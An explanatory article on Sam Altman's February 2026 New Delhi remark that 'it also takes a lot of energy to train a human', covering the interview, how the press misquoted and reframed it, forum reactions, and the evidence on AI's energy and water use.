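# The public backlash to Sam Altman's remark about the energy it takes "to train a human", February 2026

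## What Altman said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026

On 20 February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience in New Delhi that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". An interviewer had been asking him how much water and electricity the chatbot uses. Altman then cited the twenty years' worth of food that people eat before they "get smart", and the whole of human evolution. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported criticism of the comparison from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Many people also ridiculed it online.

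Altman's remark was part of a longer answer that few outlets printed in full. News accounts disagree about which question prompted the answer and about some of his words, and one or two reverse his argument.

### The summit and the interview

Altman was in India for the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. The summit opened on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and the organisers extended it by a day, to 21 February, because so many people came. More than twenty heads of state attended, as did the leaders of the big AI companies, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The early summits were mostly about safety, while this one was in large part a trade fair, with over 300 exhibitors.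 "Planet" was one of its official themes, so a question about the resources AI consumes was unsurprising.

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and has run it since 2019. India was an important market for the company. Outlook Business reported that he said in a speech at the summit that more than 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, over a third of them students. He also suggested that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, than outside them. He was already measuring human and machine thinking on the same scale. OpenAI was raising money at the time, reportedly at a valuation of more than $800 billion, according to Matteo Wong of The Atlantic, whose essay on the remark also ran in Kritik Bakış as *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026).

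Altman made the remark at an Express Adda, one of the live interviews that the newspaper The Indian Express holds with public figures (an adda is an informal gathering for talk). Anant Goenka, executive director of The Indian Express Group, asked the questions. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), an unsigned summary of the session, describes it as part interview and part game, with more than forty rapid-fire questions in an hour. Altman therefore had very little time for any one subject. He covered China, jobs, surveillance, his quarrel with Elon Musk and the mistake of not taking shares in his own company. Some reporters put him onstage at the summit and others on its sidelines; the event seems to have been the newspaper's own, held during the summit.

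Most sources date the interview to Friday 20 February, but Business Today dated it to Saturday, which would be the 21st. The Friday date has some independent support. In the Stellar Moments summary, Altman mentions having spoken to Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, just before the event, and Modi's post about their meeting, reproduced in NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*, is dated 20 February.

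### Why AI's electricity use was already in dispute

Altman's argument depends on the distinction between training and inference. Training is the one-off computation that produces an AI model. A company feeds a huge amount of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and a program changes the numbers a little at a time until the network predicts the data well. For a large model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and uses a great deal of energy. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, or query. Each query uses a little energy, but there are billions of them.

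Engineers usually state the energy for one query in watt-hours. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill. The battery of a recent iPhone stores about 15 watt-hours.

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. That includes data centres that handle email, video, banking and other services, so AI's share was smaller. It would be hard to explain why the argument was so heated from that figure alone.

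The worry was mostly about growth in electricity demand. By 2030, according to agency projections quoted by Business Today, data centres could account for over a fifth of that growth in advanced economies. By then the United States is on course to use more electricity for processing data, largely because of AI, than for making aluminium, steel, cement and chemicals combined. Business Today also reported that data-centre demand rose by more than three quarters between 2023 and 2024, which looks far too steep for the industry as a whole. It cited a United Nations forecast that total world electricity demand will rise by over 10,000 terawatt-hours by 2035, about as much as all the advanced economies use today.

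In the essay at Kritik Bakış, Wong pointed out that some data-centre builders are putting up private gas-fired plants for power, and that others are keeping coal plants open. People could easily talk past each other if some were thinking of the small figure for a single query, or of the 1.5%, while others were thinking of a new gas turbine near their homes.

### The exchange, in order

Goenka had asked Altman to address common criticisms of AI, and the first was about water. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and data centres typically use large amounts of water to keep the equipment from overheating, as The American Bazaar explained. In evaporative cooling, some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. That water is consumed, because the vapour drifts off and nobody downstream can use it.

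"Water is totally fake," Altman said, immediately adding that "it used to be true." He explained that "we used to do evaporative cooling in data centers" but no longer did. It isn't clear whom he meant by "we." In the Fortune report *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) took him to mean the data centres behind ChatGPT, and noted that 56% of all data centres worldwide still use some form of evaporative cooling.

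As an example of what he was objecting to, Altman then said that people on the internet tell each other not to use ChatGPT because "it's 17 gallons [about 64 litres] of water for each query or whatever". He called that "completely untrue" and "totally insane", with "no connection to reality". As far as the printed accounts show, Altman introduced the figure, not Goenka, so he himself chose to rebut a version of the water complaint that was very easy to refute.

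He conceded more on electricity. "What is fair, though," he said, "is the energy consumption, not per query, but in total". He said the world was now "using so much AI" that the problem was real, and "we need to move towards nuclear or wind and solar very quickly". In Business Today's text he adds this to his answer about water without being prompted, while in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account he is answering a separate question about electricity. In both versions, before he mentioned training humans, he had accepted the main point of the people who worry about AI's energy use.

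Goenka next cited an interview with Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and asked whether one ChatGPT query really used as much energy as 1.5 iPhone charges, according to TechRound. Business Today doesn't report Goenka's question, but says Altman disputed a claim attributed to Gates that a query used one charge, down from an earlier estimate of ten. Both outlets give the figure second-hand. Altman replied, "There's no way it's anything close to that much," and said the amount was "way, way, way less". His reply applies to either outlet's figure, because even one charge is roughly 15 watt-hours, more than forty times the average of 0.34 watt-hours per query that he published in June 2025.

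He could have left it there. Instead he turned to the way people make the comparison. "One of the things that is always unfair," he said, is that people set the energy behind a model's training against "how much it costs a human to do one inference query". Then came the remark:

"But it also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman said. Some of the crowd laughed, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. It takes "like, 20 years of life", Altman said, as well as all the food "you eat during that time before you get smart". He said it also took "the very widespread evolution of the hundred billion people" who had ever lived, who had "learned not to get eaten by predators" and to "figure out science and whatever to produce you".

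The last part of Altman's remark drew much less attention. He said the "fair comparison" is between the energy ChatGPT takes to answer a question, once the model has been trained, and the energy a human takes. "Measured that way", he said, AI had "probably" already caught up on energy efficiency. He gives no figure for either ChatGPT or a human in any of the printed accounts.

It is hard to know what the audience's laughter meant. The session was quick and fairly playful, and the sentence was structured like a joke, with an unexpected technical word followed by a pause. But Altman was also making an argument. He spent the next several sentences explaining himself in earnest and ended with a factual claim about efficiency.

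### The argument

The accounts differ on what Altman was replying to. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes a question about the energy demands of training large models, and Wong describes one about the resources needed both to train and to run them. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient* describes a rapid-fire question about the energy behind each ChatGPT query, which fits the Gates question as TechRound gives it. The Outlook Business version is the most likely, since TechRound reports what Goenka actually asked, and Business Today also places the Gates claim just before the remark. If it is right, Altman brought up training himself to object to an argument Goenka hadn't made.

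Altman objected to an argument that compares the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. He is right that anyone who argues this way is making an unfair comparison, because training energy is used once and spread over every answer the model will ever give, while a person uses energy again for each answer.

Altman then said that a human answer seems to take little energy only because the energy spent once on developing the person, including about twenty years of food, is left out. He added that what a twenty-year-old can do also depends on a body and brain that evolution shaped and on knowledge that earlier generations worked out, so in some sense the energy those generations used should count too.

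Altman said the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person who has already grown up uses to answer one. This leaves out the energy used to train the model, as well as the twenty years of food and the hundred billion people he had mentioned on the human side.

Several accounts of the interview get this wrong. In The Mainstream's *Sam Altman defends AI energy use, compares ChatGPT efficiency to humans*, he proposes comparing one ChatGPT answer with everything a 20-year-old has consumed in a lifetime. That would repeat the mismatch he was complaining about, but in the machine's favour. Outlook Business's headline says he argued that AI training is energy-efficient compared with the 20-year human learning cycle, which he did not claim. Not all the misreadings were hostile. The Stellar Moments summary calls the argument "genuinely useful",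 and treats it as advice to compare a model's training costs with "the full cost of producing a human".

Altman is partly to blame for this. He spent about twice as many words on the energy he was going to exclude as on the comparison he wanted to make. He also didn't need to mention evolution. If the fair test leaves out everything that happened before the question was asked, it makes no difference whether that was twenty years of meals or the whole history of the species. Listeners heard a long, vivid passage about the energy it takes to produce a person, then a short technical one about queries, so it isn't surprising that they remembered the first.

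The comparison Altman called fair is per query, which fits awkwardly with what he had told Goenka a minute or two earlier, that the fair worry was energy "not per query, but in total". Even if AI has become as efficient as people at answering a single question, that doesn't settle the worry about the total, which also depends on how many questions people ask. Altman expected that number to become enormous. In the same interview, according to Stellar Moments, he asked how many GPUs (the chips on which most AI models run) each person would like to have working for them. He reported that some people say a thousand, which for eight billion people makes eight trillion chips. He said that nobody could deliver that many soon, and that the attempt would be the "most expensive, complex infrastructure project" the world had ever taken on together.

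Whether AI has in fact caught up depends on which energy uses one counts for AI and for humans, and on numbers that Altman left out.

### The Forbes India interview

Wong wrote that Altman gave "an almost identical statement" to Forbes India at the same summit, and concluded that Altman "didn't fumble his words". Hyderabad Mail's *Sam Altman says AI work cheaper than experts* describes an interview with "Forbes", probably the same one, since much of it concerns India as a market for OpenAI. By that account, Altman said human intelligence takes decades of biological training and a continuous supply of energy, while AI systems keep getting more efficient per unit of output.

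The reporter paraphrased instead of quoting, so "biological training" may not be Altman's own phrase. Still, the reasoning is recognisably the same as at the Express Adda: people take a lot of time and resources to produce, and the comparison should measure the resources used for each task at the inference stage. The ancestors, the predators and the word "probably" are missing. The claim is also broader, because Altman was now talking about money as well as energy, and about experts instead of people in general. He said AI could produce work comparable to an expert's for less.

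In that setting, the comparison might be meant to help an employer choose between a model and a specialist. The employer wants to know what each piece of work costs and has no reason to consider what it took to raise the specialist. Much of the rest of the interview was about jobs and schools. Altman said that AI would change work without eliminating it, that knowing how to code mattered less than it used to, and that schools would have to teach critical thinking and problem-solving to students who have AI tools.

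The repetition is decent evidence that Altman had thought about the remark beforehand and didn't just slip under rapid questioning. It is weaker evidence of how he regards people, which is what many of his critics wanted to know. Amodei of Anthropic had also made this kind of analogy about a week before Wong's essay, likening the training of AI models to human evolution and everyday learning. In Wong's summary at Kritik Bakış, though, that comparison is about how models learn, not the energy they use.

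### The words in print and on the clip

Most of the differences between the printed versions are minor differences in transcription. Wong's text keeps the "like"s and the "you know", which Business Today removed, and is probably the closest to how Altman sounded. In Wong's version people learn to "figure out science and whatever", while Quiroz-Gutierrez has "science or whatever". In Gizmodo's version a person needs all the food "you eat before that time", which makes little sense and must be a mishearing. Punctuation slightly changes the meaning of the answer about water. Business Today ends a sentence after "now that we don't do that". Ammon News, in *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too*, joins those words to the next sentence, so that Altman seems to be saying that the 17-gallon stories appeared after the industry had changed its cooling. Either could be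 right, because sentence breaks are often unclear in speech.

The Guardian's misquotation is more serious. In the opening of its report, as excerpted by AInauten, Altman says that growing up takes "about 20 years of life" and all the food "you consume" before "you become smart". He said "like" rather than "about", "eat" rather than "consume" and "get" rather than "become". Those changes only make him sound a little more formal. But The Guardian also left out his words about a person doing "one inference query", which joined his complaint about how people discuss the training of AI directly to the sentence about training a human.

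Without those words, Altman seems to be comparing the energy it takes to train a model with the energy it takes to raise a child. He had objected to people comparing the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. The missing phrase also described a person answering a question as a machine performing inference, one sentence before he described growing up as training. The cut therefore made his reasoning look cruder than it was, and it hid some of the language most likely to annoy people.

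An account on X called Chief Nerd posted a clip of the exchange on 21 February. According to Tom's Hardware, the clip begins with Altman's complaint about what is "always unfair in this comparison". If so, viewers heard the full remark and the "fair comparison" after it, but not his statement shortly before that concern about AI's total energy use was fair.

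## How the clip spread online and what people objected to

Altman had at least two public engagements in New Delhi on Friday 20 February. NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman To Interact With IIT Delhi Students* (2026) announced the first, a morning talk at the Indian Institute of Technology with the investor Vinod Khosla. The second was the Express Adda, held that evening at The Leela Palace hotel. Chitkara University (2026), the event's academic partner, posted an account of "the evening" dated 20 February, which is further evidence against the Saturday date in Business Today (2026).

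### From X to the forums, 21 to 24 February

Chief Nerd posted the clip on X on Saturday 21 February, with a caption that left out more of Altman's remarks than the clip did. The caption, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026), ends at the twenty years of food. Like The Guardian's report, it omits the words about "one inference query", so anyone who read it without playing the video missed the comparison Altman called fair.

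The technology news site TechCrunch reported the remark the same day. Its article, *Sam Altman would like to remind you that humans use a lot*, kept both the passage about evolution and the "fair comparison". Some copies of the headline omit the word "to" ("would like remind you"), and Ammon News ran the story with the same error, which makes that version easy to trace.

Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, replied to Altman on X on Sunday 22 February. Mishra (2026) summarised his post that day in *Sridhar Vembu opposes Altman's comparison of AI & human energy use*, written for Inshorts, an Indian app for very short news items.

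On Monday the story reached the American business press and the forums. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026), a thread based on the TechCrunch report, received 142 comments, the first at 10:43 in the morning. Reddit users were also arguing about the remark. Quiroz-Gutierrez published the Fortune report, which mentioned the laughter in the audience, early on Tuesday 24 February.

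### The critics whom reporters named

Vembu, Zoho's billionaire chief scientist, wrote that he did not want a world where "we equate a piece of technology to a human being". He said he worked for one in which technology would "quietly recede into the background". Republic World's *'AI May Pose A Serious Challenge To Our Self-Worth'* (2026) reported another post after the summit, in which he wrote that AI might seriously challenge people whose self-worth rests on the economic value they add. He seems to have worried more about people coming to value themselves by their output than about Altman's calculations.

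The news site Decrypt reported that Vembu was in the room when Altman spoke. This may be true, but other accounts don't confirm it. The American Bazaar described him as "present at the summit", and Republic World also reported that he attended. The summit was at Bharat Mandapam, according to NDTV, but Altman gave the interview at The Leela Palace hotel. A New York Post report, which survives as Awesome Capital's *OpenAI’s Altman blasts AI concerns around water usage as ‘fake’* (2026), says Vembu posted "following the summit". None of these accounts places him at the hotel, and the parts of his post that reporters quoted don't mention hearing Altman in person. Someone could easily have misreported his attendance at the summit as presence at the interview.

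Reporters also often quoted Matt Stoller, research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies. He wrote on X that Altman was "saying a really big spreadsheet and a baby are morally equivalent". Altman had compared only amounts of energy, and two things can use the same amount without being morally equivalent. Stoller's line was short and easy to picture, and both The American Bazaar and Observer's *Sam Altman Defends A.I. Energy Use With Human Comparison, Sparking Debate* (2026) quoted it.

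The coverage made the number of prominent critics look larger than it was. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported criticism from technology executives and sustainability advocates but named only Vembu. The New York Post wrote that "fellow techies blasted" the comparison, but it also quoted only Vembu. Observer, The American Bazaar and Inshorts used his post too.

### What the forum threads can show

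Forum comments showed a wider range of opinion, though not a representative one. On Slashdot, some users can score comments from −1 to 5. A registered user's comment normally starts at 1 or 2, so three or four approving votes can raise it to the top score. At least four comments on the remark reached 5, and two of those were mostly abuse of Altman.

The votes don't measure accuracy either. A comment by the user burtosis scored 5 even though it claimed, without a source, that one low-quality chatbot request takes 40 watt-hours, nearly 120 times the average Altman had published. The thread is good evidence that people made particular objections and that a few other users liked them, but it doesn't show how many people agreed.

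The evidence from Reddit is thinner. NDTV reported that users had called the comparison "evil", "dystopian" and "anti-human", and quoted three comments without vote counts. These may not be typical, since a reporter looking for a story about outrage is likely to pick outraged comments. NDTV also wrongly reported Altman as saying that twenty years of a person's life and food were equivalent to the energy used to train a model.

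The summary at the top of the Slashdot thread included both Altman's concession about total energy use and the mismatched comparison he was objecting to. Users had a much fairer account than Chief Nerd's caption, but most of those who commented were still scathing, so missing context can't explain all of the anger.

### The objections

Many forum users complained, in cruder terms than Vembu and Stoller, that Altman was equating people with machines. One Slashdot user told the others, "You're livestock," meaning that a billionaire sees them that way. A Tom's Hardware reader pointed out that, unlike a machine, a human is alive, can think for itself and can grow its own food if it wants to.

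Others objected that Altman was treating childhood as a production cost. One Reddit user in NDTV's report found it frightening that he seemed to see no value in human life beyond a "cost/benefit analysis". A Slashdot user imagined a sales pitch telling customers to "think of the savings!!!" because ChatGPT never needs to pay for its daughter's piano lessons.

The commentator Jeff Johnson objected to the word "training". *More Robotic Than the Robots*, a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, did too, and wondered whether Altman realised that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence". On this view, Altman had confused the end with the means, since parents don't feed a child for twenty years to get answers out of it.

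Some Slashdot users turned that thought into an argument about energy. One, dgatwood, called the energy that goes into raising people "a committed cost" that using AI does not reduce, because people will keep having children whether or not anyone trains another model. Another, Viol8, pointed out that workers who lose their jobs to AI will still eat and drink.

This is probably the best argument in the thread, because it also applies to the comparison Altman called fair. Someone who has ChatGPT answer a question still uses energy to keep their own brain running while it answers. Unless there are fewer people, most of the energy AI uses is in addition to what humans use.

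Critics who raised the environment accused Altman of changing the subject. A user called Tom, in a comment that also scored 5, wrote that nobody controls how many people there are, but "we DO have control over how much electricity we feed into AI systems". Another user, geekmux, complained angrily that ordinary Americans had had to buy energy-saving light bulbs and put up with water restrictions while AI companies strained the grid. He wanted the country to switch off all AI for three months and see what happened to electricity bills.

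The charge is only partly fair, given what Altman had already conceded, and Tom's Hardware credited him for calling for cleaner power. But a Slashdot user called Skjellifetti2 questioned his statement that the world was "using so much AI", asking how much the world really relied on it and whether anybody had figures.

Some people took the remark to mean that Altman would like there to be fewer humans, though he said nothing close to that. A commenter on the Tom's Hardware article, kva13, wrote that if AI is so efficient, the next step is to "slaughter all humans". One Slashdot user cited Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge as regimes that had treated lives as variables to optimise, but acknowledged that this was not "the same thing".

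The milder objection, that Altman wants AI to do people's work, is much stronger. Comparing the energy used per answer mainly interests someone who could get the answer from either a person or an AI, and Altman had told Forbes India that AI could do work comparable to an expert's for less money. The Slashdot user wakeboarder thought Altman's real aim was to "displace the salary you get" and control it himself.

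Much of the rest was mockery. Somebody wrote that even human brains use a lot of energy, "except for Sam Altman's". A reader of Tom's Hardware blamed the two years Altman spent at Stanford before dropping out. Several people mentioned films, including The Matrix, in which machines farm humans for power. The most exact joke came from bugs2squash on Slashdot, who reckoned that 50 gigajoules over twenty years gets you an adult human being, while the same energy put into AI gets you an "offensive bogus video ad for a political campaign". That figure works out at a little over 1,600 kilocalories a day, which is a reasonable average for someone growing up and more accurate than the numbers in some of the serious comments.

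### Users who partly agreed with him

A minority on Slashdot thought that Altman had a point. Qbertino cited the morning and evening commute and all the infrastructure that keeps office workers in "bullshit-jobs", but couldn't say how much weight the point deserved. This argument counts cars and office buildings, as well as food, on the human side of the comparison. Another user, dfghjk, replied that Altman didn't have a point, "not in the slightest".

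The most careful defence came from the user ceoyoyo, who compared the energy in a hamburger with the energy an AI chip uses. A Big Mac contains about 570 kilocalories, or 2.4 million joules, and the body can extract about 95% of that. An Nvidia H100, a chip used to run AI models, draws perhaps 500 watts in use, so one burger would power it for about an hour and a quarter. In that time, ceoyoyo wrote, a typical image model could make a few thousand pictures, while an artist might struggle to finish one.

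The arithmetic is right, but it covers only the chip's electricity, not the cooling or the training of the image model. It also concerns pictures, whereas Altman was talking about questions to ChatGPT. When another user objected that the brain also runs the body and handles the senses, ceoyoyo agreed that the brain was probably more efficient for each operation, but thought it generally less efficient for each finished task. ceoyoyo thought Altman was "not wrong" on "this specific point", and attributed the "wild energy needs" he kept talking about to his wish to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

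Dæmon S., a user on Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums, was less willing to side with Altman. By the user's rough calculation, the world's data centres, excluding cryptocurrency, use about 1.5 exajoules of electricity a year (an exajoule is a billion gigajoules), while eight billion human brains use about 5.1 exajoules of energy. The figures seemed to favour Altman, but the user concluded "hell no!", arguing that the AI side was ignoring several factors. The calculation doesn't test Altman's claim, because it compares all human thinking with everything data centres do, including email and video, and doesn't account for how much work either gets done.

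On Slashdot, a user called allo faulted both sides. He noted that producing the meat in a Big Mac takes far more energy than the burger contains, which would raise the human figure in ceoyoyo's calculation. He disagreed with Altman about many things, but thought some of AI's opponents made even worse arguments. He said one side talked as if AI would "dry the oceans" and the other talked about "humans also using energy", when either could have looked up what AI uses per person and compared it with other everyday activities.

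## Press coverage and the environmental objections

Few of the journalists who covered the remark looked up any figures. Most printed only Altman's sentences and a line or two about the negative reaction. Quiroz-Gutierrez at Fortune added projections of AI's future water use and a caveat about Altman's energy figure, and Eric Berger at The Guardian got a reply to Altman from Mike Weinstein.

### What reporters added to the quotation

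Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out that Altman's average of 0.34 watt-hours per query predated OpenAI's GPT-5 model, and that the energy used depends on what people ask for. Safia Kazi, writing for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage computer systems, cites a study in which generating a video took 2,000 times as much energy as generating text. So an average can go out of date just because people start asking for different things.

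However, Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated as fact Altman's claim that OpenAI had moved away from evaporative cooling, and the only site he described was a new one in Texas.

Mark Tyson of Tom's Hardware pointed out a flaw in Altman's argument without using numbers. If human evolution counts toward the energy used to train a human, he asked, shouldn't it also count toward AI's total, since humans invented computers? "Aliens didn't provide the blueprints for ENIAC," he wrote, naming one of the first electronic computers. TechSpot, another hardware site, cited official projections of electricity demand and noted that Altman never revealed how much energy OpenAI uses. Graham Barlow's TechRadar article, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*, included both Altman's denial about water and his admission about energy in its headline, and noted that the exchange occurs about 27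 minutes into the video.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman: Know What Else Used a Lot of Energy? Human Civilization* is mostly mockery, but it also explains that no regulations require data centres to disclose their water and energy use, and that nondisclosure agreements usually keep employees and business partners quiet.

Some of the environmental criticism that appeared in coverage of the remark predated it. Noman Bashir, an MIT researcher, was discussing the industry in general when he told MIT's news outlet that companies were building data centres too fast to power them sustainably, so most of the electricity would have to come from fossil fuels. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups warned in a letter to Congress that AI and data centres were "threatening Americans' economic, environmental, climate and water security" (WIRED, 2025). Both statements are relevant to what Altman said,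 but readers could easily have mistaken them for responses to it. The coverage included very little from climate researchers or campaign groups who were responding to him.

### Headlines and paraphrases that went further than Altman

The word "wasteful", which caused some of the trouble, came from press coverage, not from Altman. Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human*, criticised Altman at length. Its headline ended by saying humans "Eat All That Wasteful Food", but Altman never called food wasteful, and the body of the article doesn't use the word. Altman also didn't complain that people take longer to train than AI. He said only that they take about twenty years. Decrypt applied "wasteful" to human existence, which was also the outlet's wording.

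Other headlines attributed jokes to Altman that he didn't make. The Register's *Altman: You think AI is inefficient? Try raising a human* and Gizmodo's headline both put his name and a colon before the words, as newspapers do with quotations. Boing Boing's *OpenAI CEO reduces childhood to a power bill* went furthest. It added scraped knees and bedtime stories, and described Altman as "concluding" that people are "very slow, snack-powered neural networks". This is satire, but that is much less obvious to readers who haven't seen the clip.

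The more serious mistakes were in the articles. Altman said AI had probably caught up "measured that way", meaning by comparing the energy a trained model uses for one answer with the energy a person uses for one. Landymore left out the sentences describing that measure, so "measured that way" followed directly after the hundred billion ancestors. Tyson also linked the two, reasoning that AI catches up if we add evolution to the human side.

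In their versions of the remark, AI looks efficient only because the human total includes the energy used over all of human history. Almost any machine would look efficient by that measure. Altman had claimed that AI could match a person's energy efficiency even without counting that history, which is a bolder claim and one that could be tested.

Barlow printed the missing sentences, then criticised Altman for comparing a human's lifetime energy use with the energy used by one AI response, the comparison those sentences rule out. The Register reported Altman as saying that training is AI's biggest use of energy, a claim that doesn't appear in the fuller transcripts. The developers' site daily.dev carried a summary of The Register's article that described him as arguing that training and running AI took less energy than raising a human, or than all of human evolution.

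TechRadar later returned to the remark in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*. Barlow had found the comparison "reductive, and faintly cynical", but the new headline called it "a staunch defense of the cost of AI training". In the article's version of the remark, people eat for twenty years before they "get started" instead of "get smart".

### Coverage in other countries

Indian outlets gave the interview the most space, and some of them repeated Altman's case without questioning it. Outlook Business, for example, stated as fact in its opening summary that modern data centres had shifted away from evaporative cooling. The Hindustan Times, however, attempted its own calculation.

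Altman's remark was a minor story in Germany. heise online's *Sam Altman* led with his view that putting data centres in space, an idea Elon Musk has promoted, is "ridiculous" for now, because launches cost too much and nobody can repair a broken chip there. The comparison with humans came only at the very end, where the reporter called it strange.

Australia's 9News had one of the more accurate headlines in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Defends AI Resource Usage* (2026), since it continued "Arguing Humans Use Energy Too". The Australian edition of Complex was bolder in *OpenAI's Sam Altman Defends AI's Energy Costs*, stating in the subheading that his claim about efficiency "appears to be untrue".

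Sober reports also changed his argument. In Pakistan, Samaa TV reported Altman as saying that critics ignore years of nurturing and education. A few days later, in the Philippines, The Manila Times' *Altman defends artificial intelligence energy use compared to human training* (2026) listed food, education, housing and transport. In the transcripts, he mentions twenty years of life and the food a person eats. The additions are reasonable guesses at what else it takes to raise someone, but they make the human side of the comparison much larger than he did, which makes his case look stronger.

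The Irish site TechCentral.ie, drawing on the American business channel CNBC, opened its report with the issue of water. It also gave a different account of the question about Bill Gates, in which Altman was responding to a suggestion by Gates that the efficiency of the human brain shows how much more efficient AI could become. TechRound's version of the question mentions only iPhone charges.

Both accounts could be true if Goenka cited two of Gates's comments or one long one. CNBC's account would explain why Altman complained about what is always unfair in "this comparison", as if someone had already compared AI with people. If CNBC was right, the comparison wasn't Altman's idea, and it is less strange that he answered a question about electricity by talking about humans. He still seems to have added the twenty years of food himself.

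### The environmental objections

Energy is a poor measure of harm to the climate, because a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does far more damage than one from a wind farm. Altman compared AI and people only by energy use. Even if he is right, his comparison doesn't measure emissions. Bashir worried about this, as did Wong in the essay at Kritik Bakış.

The same objection applies to humans. Landymore conceded that bringing up people in industrial countries takes a lot of resources, and that people should cut their emissions and eat less meat. The objection means that Altman's measure can't settle whether AI does better or worse than a person, but it doesn't prove that AI does worse.

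Altman had called for a quick move to nuclear, wind and solar power, which partly answers the environmental objections. Gizmodo read this as handing the problem to the energy industry. That reading is a little harsh, but AI companies choose where and how fast to build, and data centres that open before the clean power arrives will run on whatever power is available.

Barlow's main objection was about growth, and in particular whether billions of daily queries create a level of demand that nobody has had to plan for. If a company halves the energy per query while people ask five times as many questions, its energy use still rises to 2.5 times what it was. TechSpot quotes International Energy Agency projections that data centres will go from using about 415 terawatt-hours a year to about 945 by 2030, with AI responsible for much of the increase. It also cites a projection from a Department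 of Energy report that data centres could use around 12% of US electricity by 2028.

This is probably the strongest of the environmental objections, and Altman had already conceded it before he turned to efficiency.

Landymore asked why, if AI is as efficient as Altman claims, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't disclose its energy use, water use and emissions. It's a good question, because without those figures readers have to take Altman's "probably" on his authority. But secrecy isn't evidence that the numbers are bad, since companies also hide flattering figures for commercial reasons.

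Landymore argued that the resources people use at least keep civilisation going, since water for crops feeds someone and fuel keeps someone warm. He then asked what AI's electricity was producing, and listed unreliable answers, fake images and chatbots that encourage suicidal users. The list is one-sided because it leaves out everything people find useful about these systems.

In his reply to Altman in The Guardian, Weinstein cited OpenAI's own finding that 70% of ChatGPT messages were not work-related. This is a problem for Altman's remark because when somebody chats with ChatGPT in the evening, usually no person would have answered instead, so there is no human energy use to compare with the machine's. But the figure doesn't show that 70% of the messages were worthless, since a question about a rash also counts as not work-related.

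Jonathan Koomey, a researcher who studies the energy and water that computing uses, told WIRED that it all comes back to "what is the value of the service being delivered?" Molly Taft, who wrote the WIRED story, thought this explained much of the anger. A burger takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce and a cotton T-shirt more than 700, but hardly anyone objects. She suggested that people who object to a chatbot's water use are really rejecting the idea that AI is worth any water. If she's right, lower estimates of AI's water use won't change many minds.

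### Was the water problem "totally fake"?

Altman was right to reject the claim that each ChatGPT query uses 17 gallons of water. ChatGPT answers billions of prompts a day, according to Tom's Guide's *Should you feel guilty using ChatGPT?* At 17 gallons each, just one billion prompts would use 17 billion gallons, roughly what data centres in the United States used directly in all of 2023, according to a study cited in CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026).

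Altman's figure of 17 gallons per query may have started as a mistake about units. In April 2023, Danelski (2023) announced a University of California, Riverside study in *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water*, writing that 20 to 50 queries used about half a litre of water, "around 17 ounces". Someone could get Altman's figure by misremembering ounces as gallons and forgetting that the amount covered dozens of queries. The result is between 2,600 and 6,400 times the study's estimate. There's no proof that this happened. Altman added "or whatever", and he could have been half-remembering a post or exaggerating on the spot.

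Taft reported that the journalist Karen Hao had acknowledged an error in her book *Empire of AI*. Hao had written that a Google data centre planned near Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. That figure was about a thousand times too high because of a misunderstanding about units. By the corrected figure, the data centre could still need more water than all the residents use, in a country that has had nearly fifteen years of drought.

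Most people have quoted the Riverside study less carefully than it was written. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, depending on when and where it ran. In June 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about a third of a millilitre. Newer models and equipment explain part of the difference, but Amanda Caswell at Tom's Guide thought a bigger reason was that the researchers had included the water power plants use to generate electricity, while Altman almost certainly had not.

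Other companies' figures vary in the same way. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, compares Google's 0.26 millilitres of water for a typical text prompt with the French company Mistral's 45 millilitres for a 400-token reply (a few hundred words). Google's figure covers only cooling, while Mistral's also includes indirect use. Even Mistral's figure is about 1,400 times smaller than 17 gallons.

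It isn't obvious whether the water used by power plants should be counted. Koomey has come to think it should be left out, because people rarely count it for other industries. The argument for including it is that the water is used up either way, and that leaving it out rewards a company for saving water at its own site by using more electricity generated elsewhere.

Altman's explanation, that "we" no longer use evaporative cooling, is harder to confirm. OpenAI's models once depended on it. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 was built in data centres in Iowa, and described how such buildings pump water to cooling towers on hot days. Microsoft, which ran the Iowa sites, introduced a design in August 2024 that uses no water for cooling, but this doesn't change the data centres that are already running.

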